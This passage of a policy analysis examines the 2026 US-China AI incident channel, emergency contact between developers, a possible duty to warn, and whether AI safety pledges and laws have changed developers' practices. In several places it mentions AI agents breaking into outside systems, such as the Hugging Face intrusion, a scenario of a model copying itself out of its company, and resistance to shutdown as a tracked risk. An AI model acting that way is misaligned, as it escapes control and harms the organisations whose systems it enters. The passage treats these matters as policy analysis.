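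When President Xi Jinping ended his visit to Washington on 25 September 2026, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, quotes the two governments' nearly identical announcements. The American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's name for AI, and promises further talks by November, while the Chinese one uses "AI" and promises them in November. China's foreign ministry said that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but did not adopt it. The difference in terms is probably harmless, unless one side later claims that the channel covers only the most advanced systems.

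The channel has a weaker legal basis than the 1963 hotline. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) calls it part of a "consensus", the White House described it in a fact sheet, and neither government appears to have published a signed text. As InfoCom points out, the American announcement left out the starting date, which incidents would qualify, and what each side would tell the other.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, had held the first talks on AI earlier that month in New York, during their regular trade negotiations (Wallstreetcn's *商务部*). This arrangement helps because the two men already meet often, but it also ties the AI channel to trade. A quarrel over tariffs could therefore interrupt it, much as the quarrel over Taiwan interrupted the naval talks.

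More than six weeks after the announcement, the channel evidently did not exist yet. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported on 11 November that Bessent expected the two countries to create it and share testing methods at the coming dialogue in Shenzhen. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round. By early December, neither government appears to have announced the results of that round or any use of the channel.

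Other understandings between the two governments were just as informal. Bessent told an American television channel that Trump and Xi had agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement mentioned this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In September the two sides had promised to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026)). By early December their militaries had still not finished a memorandum on preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

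The two governments also have to decide which incidents justify a call. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, the July intrusion would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. A low threshold would give officials more practice with the channel, but it would also require more embarrassing admissions. Neither threshold would help countries outside the channel, such as Australia, which has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health portals.

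Triolo adds that each government would first need a domestic system that requires AI companies to report serious incidents, because it can't warn other governments about incidents it doesn't know about. In the United States, only a few states have such laws, and they require reports of only a narrow range of incidents.

A government might not believe a call even if it comes quickly. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, but the country that is hit may be unable to tell them apart. An American official might call Beijing to say that a rogue agent had shut down a Chinese hospital by mistake, but a government behind a deliberate attack would say the same thing. The United States could make the call more credible by having the developer switch off the model and by handing over the agent's logs. But the logs might reveal secrets about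 the model, and Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information.

### Emergency contact between developers

The leading developers do not appear to have announced their own emergency line. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement lets members share information about threats, but the Forum has not published any requirement that they answer urgent calls at any hour. Many senior staff at American developers know one another, often from working together. OpenAI reached Hugging Face on the day it realised that its agents were responsible. Personal contacts are quick, but they fail when the person is asleep or has changed jobs. American and Chinese developers also have fewer such contacts with each other, and an American engineer who sent technical details to China might break export rules.

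Competitors in another industry set up an emergency line without a treaty. In the early 2000s, the nonprofit Packet Clearing House began running a telephone network for companies that carry internet traffic. An engineer could reach a rival's control room by dialling the number that identifies the rival's network. The companies had a strong shared interest because a fault in one network can quickly spread to others.

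Mengesha wants developers to prepare their responses as well as their contacts. Otherwise, he argues, they would have the most important conversations for the first time during a crisis. An independent panel would write scenarios for his proposed Scenario Response Registry, such as one in which a model copies itself out of a company but fails to improve itself further. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would compare the plans, point out gaps and revise the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

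In the Friday night example, A might plan on the cloud provider switching off the rented servers within an hour, while the provider planned to wait for a court order. The registry would reveal the conflict months before an emergency. Some of the plans could stay confidential, so A would not have to publish its weaknesses.

Agreed triggers may also help developers cooperate. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change, in which players could avert a catastrophe by jointly contributing enough money. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know how much was enough, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. Developers who disagree about when a model counts as having escaped may likewise wait for one another to act. The nuclear industry's incident scale is a partial remedy. It runs from 1 for an anomaly to 7 for a major accident such as Chernobyl, so an official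 who hears "level 5" can grasp the severity without a long explanation.

Mengesha thinks transparency may be enough to improve coordination substantially without legal commitments. But his proposal relies on the state more than this suggests, since a public authority would run the registry and could reward good plans with lighter regulation or government contracts. Developers could start smaller, with a list of duty officers and an unannounced exercise twice a year.

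Chinese developers would be the hardest to include and perhaps the most useful. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that emergency response and cross-border exercises were among the most obvious gaps in national preparations. Several Chinese developers contributed to their report, but none of the three leading American developers did.

### What a duty to warn would add

The United States and the Soviet Union added a duty to use the hotline eight years after they set it up. Under an agreement of September 1971, each had to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. A similar duty to report escaped models would settle in advance whether to call, which companies might otherwise argue about during the emergency. If A's engineers knew the law required them to call, they would not have to wait for a manager to decide whether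 the call was worth the embarrassment.

A statute could also protect the company that gives a warning. If company A's warning to company B turns out to be wrong, B may want compensation for the days it lost. The two companies could rule out such claims in a contract, but only legislation can protect A from claims by its customers and from antitrust prosecution. This protection is probably the best argument for a law on warnings, and the law could provide it without requiring companies to warn each other.

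If a treaty had required China to answer, its refusal in 2023 would have been a breach. But states sometimes neglect such duties when they matter most. The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, require a government to reply within 24 hours when the World Health Organization (WHO) asks about a suspected outbreak, but they set no penalty for a late reply. The WHO learned of the first known cases of Covid-19 on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health commission. It asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January and did not receive it until 3 January.

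A badly drafted duty to warn could even make warnings less believable. When a company calls voluntarily and to its own disadvantage, it shows that it takes the danger seriously. If the law punishes silence but not false alarms, companies will call about everything, and B's confidence in a warning could fall from 84 percent towards 21 percent. A narrow trigger for the duty would help, as would a follow-up report that lets the recipient check whether the danger was real.

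When one developer warns another that its model has escaped, legislators cannot make the second company trust the first, and they can do only a little to make either company faster. Speed depends mostly on whether the first company notices the escape and whether somebody at the second has practised what to do next. Operators of the Washington-Moscow hotline sent test messages every hour, often passages from literature, to make sure the line would work when they needed it. Developers could start exchanging test messages now, without waiting for Congress or an agreement with China.

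## Whether pledges or statutes have changed what developers do

AI developers have made many safety promises since 2023, and legislators have turned some of them into law. It is hard to tell whether the promises or the laws have changed much about what developers do, because companies tend to promise what they already planned to do, and legislators often require what companies have already promised.

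### Why good compliance proves little

In the early 1990s, several scholars noticed that governments kept most of their treaties although hardly anyone punished breaches. Abram and Antonia Chayes concluded that most breaches happened because the wording was vague or governments lacked the means to comply, so persuasion and practical help were better remedies than penalties.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the facts but not the conclusion. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes and finds few in either. She decides that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, which is easier to play.

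Governments choose which treaties to join, so they may comply without much enforcement because they have agreed to so little. Downs and colleagues therefore measured a treaty by its depth, or how much it changes what governments do. In one of their examples, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and give the next period 95 percent of the weight of the present one. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut in tariffs, and even permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of only about 37 percent.

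The compliance rate for an AI pledge doesn't show how much the pledge changed what developers do. Suppose six of ten developers already let outsiders test their models. If only those six sign a pledge to do so, compliance is 100 percent and the pledge has changed nothing. If all ten sign and two of the other four start allowing outside tests because of it, compliance is 80 percent, but the pledge has changed two companies. Whether a developer changed its practices after signing is therefore often better evidence than compliance, and so is a comparison with similar companies that made no promise.

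### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more joined in September, and Apple the following July. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who reported flaws. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the commitments did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

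*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores 16 companies on them, using evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed about three-quarters of the time and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

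The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple scored 13. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, and eleven of them scored zero. The average for rewarding outside reports of flaws was 34 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models.

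A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company may have done more than its score suggests. Companies have good reason not to disclose how they protect their model weights, and some of the 16 companies hardly developed models. Secrecy is a weak explanation for the low score on rewards, though, because a reward works only if people know about it.

Every company reported what its models could do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since customers want that information. No company got credit for helping citizens understand the technology. The first seven signatories scored 69 percent on average, and the eight that followed in September scored 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, much of the difference comes from which companies signed first, and a high score may be weak evidence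 of what the pledge achieved.

The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". That action came in October 2023, when President Biden ordered developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Nobody revoked the voluntary commitments, so they outlasted the binding order.

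### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were easier to check because they had a deadline. Sixteen companies, later joined by four more, promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to set out which risks the company considered intolerable and what it would do about them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

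In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before the Seoul summit, Google by only a few days, so the pledge deserves little credit for those. But Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published their first frameworks in the first half of February 2025, just before or at the pledge's deadline. That timing is strong evidence that the pledge led them to write frameworks, or at least to publish them sooner.

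It is much weaker evidence that they behaved differently afterwards. Each company wrote its own thresholds and could rewrite them.

| Developer | First framework | Notable later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | In February 2026, dropped its pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | In April 2025, stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and allowed itself to adjust safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones |
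| Google | May 2024 | In February 2025, said that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones; in September 2025, added harmful manipulation and resistance to shutdown |
| xAI | February 2025, as a draft | Published the final version in August 2025, three months after its own deadline |

Google's additions to its framework in September 2025 made it stricter, so not every revision loosened the companies' commitments. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all moved towards making their precautions depend on what their rivals did, a change that a count of broken promises would miss.

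Outsiders noticed some lapses. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a short safety report about three weeks later. Sixty British legislators signed a letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, which Google denied. The dispute was partly about whether an "experimental" release counted, and nobody had the authority to settle it.

### The accord of September 2026

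The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, the AI business now called SpaceXAI, agreed to four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
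- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and auditors.

The accord states its signatories' intentions firmly but leaves most of the details vague. The signatories call the controls critical to a safe future and write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But the accord has no penalties and does not define "robust" controls. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. A company could therefore hire a friendly auditor, have it run an easy test and truthfully claim to have complied.

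When the companies met administration officials on 3 December, they agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also agreed to announce by then how they planned to introduce the controls, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim" to meet by that January date as well. More than two months after signing, the companies had little to show jointly for the accord beyond this timetable, though the dates should make a missed promise easy to spot.

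Even if every signatory complied fully, it would be hard to tell whether the accord was the reason. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the American law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that many developers already had internal safety teams. Anthropic let METR's evaluators in during October, but it had promised to do so before it signed the accord. If a signatory that had no plans for outside evaluation hires a demanding auditor by the new year and its board acts on the findings, that will be better evidence of the accord's effect than Anthropic's compliance.

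### The chemical industry's experiment

The American chemical industry's long experience with self-regulation provides useful evidence. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. By 1990, only 14 percent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30 percent a decade earlier. In October 1989, the industry's main trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices, and made it a condition of membership.

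Responsible Care set out how companies should manage pollution but not how much they should cut. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) quote a board member who described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When they studied the programme, the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

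King and Lenox found that members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. They used emissions reports from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, gave more weight to more toxic chemicals, and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Members had also started out dirtier than others in their line of business, the opposite of the selection Downs and colleagues described. A company with a bad record may have had the most to gain from the program's reputation, because outsiders found it harder to tell the good members from the bad. An AI developer with weak safeguards could have the same reason to sign an accord.

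The industry responded to such criticism by tightening the programme. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry as saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005, the industry required members to be certified by outside auditors.

Certification seems to have made little difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents. This is probably because the auditors certified a company's management system, not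 its emissions, so a plant could have excellent procedures and still pollute heavily. The accord's auditors could have the same problem if they check only whether a developer's controls are "operating as intended", because the developer decides what the controls are intended to do.

### How California enforces a company's own words

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer must explain in it, among other things, how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does in response and how it protects the weights. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. Only the state's attorney general can sue over violations, for up to $1 million each.

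Under SB 53, the state therefore enforces a standard that the company writes. A developer that skips outside testing before release breaks its promise and the law only if its framework requires that testing. It can also lower its standard, as long as it does so openly and on time. The law mostly stops companies from quietly ignoring their own policies, which is a real improvement on the Seoul commitments, but it gives cautious developers a reason to promise less.

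In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with the California law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later, it could drop its pause pledge from the voluntary policy without amending the legally required framework. Separating the documents lets a company make its most ambitious promises in one that is not legally binding, though Anthropic may have separated them simply because they serve different purposes.

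In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made an early complaint under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with advanced cyber abilities, without the misalignment safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods, and that this one could not, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. No court appears to have ruled on the dispute, though one could, whereas no court could have ruled on the dispute over Gemini.

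Legislators also choose rules that companies can accept. Pho (2026) recounts in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, before he signed SB 53. An earlier draft of SB 53 required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final version did not. Winshell (2025) writes in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill.

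California's first big case over the Hugging Face intrusion seems to rest mainly on older law. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes a claim of public nuisance under a state law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims. No court has yet tested these allegations.

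OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and notified affected organisations before the suit, according to a statement in CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The lawsuit therefore did not cause those changes. Bonta's investigation, which began in August, might have encouraged some of them, but so might embarrassment over the incident.

### Audits in Illinois and inspections in Europe

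Illinois went further than California and required safety audits of frontier developers in 2026. The law is too new to have much of a record. Crowell & Moring mention new California laws, signed in October, that set up a process for validating AI auditors. Validation may be as important as the duty to hire an auditor, because auditors may be lenient with the developers who pay them.

The law in the Indian state of Gujarat required many factories to have their pollution audited, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In an experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this for a random group of factories. Auditors in that group were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their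 measurements. They were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. All the factories in the experiment were under the same legal duty, so the difference came from the auditors' independence.

AI auditors have a harder job than pollution auditors because no instrument can measure how dangerous a model is. But the signatories of the White House accord could copy Gujarat's method of assigning and paying auditors.

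The European Union has the strongest inspection powers on paper. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to protect the models from theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and ask for access to source code. It can also order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the European market. The Commission can fine developers that refuse.

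As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or ordered a frontier model off the market. It is a new regulator and has had these powers for only four months, so this is weak evidence that the powers are useless. But it does mean that any effect so far has come from companies preparing for enforcement rather than from enforcement itself.

Many developers prepared by signing a voluntary code of practice in 2025, which sets out one way to comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, as did Mistral, a French developer that had made the Seoul pledge but was missing from METR's count. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Act still binds Meta, which has to show in some other way that it complies, whereas a company that turned down the White House accord would not have to explain itself to anyone.

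### Broken promises as deception

The Federal Trade Commission can act against a broken safety promise without any AI statute, because Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under the agency's policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to lie.

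The FTC has used this power mostly on promises about privacy. Snapchat told users that their messages disappeared, although recipients had several easy ways to keep them. In 2014, it settled with the FTC, paid nothing and accepted 20 years of outside monitoring. If a developer falsely advertised that independent experts tested every model before release, the FTC could bring a similar case. A settlement could then make the promise binding and require regular checks.

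This remedy has several weaknesses. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, only for breaking a later order. In *AMG Capital Management* (2021), the Supreme Court also took away the method the agency had most often used to recover consumers' money. A developer could argue that a false statement about its policy on catastrophic risk would affect few people's choice of chatbot. A company can also avoid liability by promising nothing definite. For example, Anthropic's statement that it expects it would slow down if others did would be very hard to prove false.

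Facebook's case shows how strong and how weak the remedy can be. The company settled charges over its privacy promises and came under a 20-year order in 2012. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking that order, far more than SB 53 is likely to cost a developer. But the order had also required regular outside assessments, which Facebook paid an accounting firm to do. In 2017, the firm found the company's privacy controls effective, although Facebook had known since 2015 that an app developer had passed users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

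An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The agency does not appear to have brought a case by early December, and it might find nothing deceptive. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the president's Super Intelligence Force, whose job includes keeping the United States ahead in AI. He is suspicious of the companies' motives and may still be a tough enforcer, but a rival developer cannot count on a remedy that depends on one agency's priorities.

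### Legal form, outside checks and publicity

So far, whether a commitment is legally binding explains little of what developers have done. SB 53 made safety frameworks compulsory after most of the leading developers had already written them. Several companies met the Seoul deadline even though they had no legal duty to do so. This comparison somewhat favors pledges, because publishing a document is easy and no AI law has been in force long enough to compare developers before and after it with much confidence.

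Outside checks failed in Responsible Care and at Facebook, where companies chose and paid the checkers, but worked in Gujarat once companies no longer chose or paid their auditors. The Gujarat auditors also measured chimney emissions. AI companies have had no comparable test, because METR's evaluators have been inside Anthropic for only about two months.

Publicity is the explanation that best fits the AI evidence. Developers did well on things outsiders could see, such as publishing a framework by a known date or describing what a model can do, and badly on guarding model weights, which outsiders can hardly see. Some of that gap reflects what Wang and colleagues could measure. But the pattern also appears in the chemical industry. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that companies there were cleaning up mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency.

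A federal law passed in 1986, after Bhopal, forced chemical companies to disclose the figures behind that pressure. It required plants to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals, which the government then published, but it did not limit those releases. James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that companies in the first report lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day it came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in *Information as Regulation* (1997) that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than their competitors did. King and Lenox relied on the same reports to find that Responsible Care was not working.

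AI developers publish safety frameworks, but each uses its own thresholds and terms, so customers and investors cannot easily compare them. A statute could require every frontier developer to report the same facts: when it began each large training run, which outside tests it completed before using or releasing the model, and how many problems found by auditors it had not yet fixed. Companies might report selectively, as some chemical plants did, so inspectors would need the right to check their reports. The public could then see which company had skipped a test without waiting for an official to decide how safe a model was.
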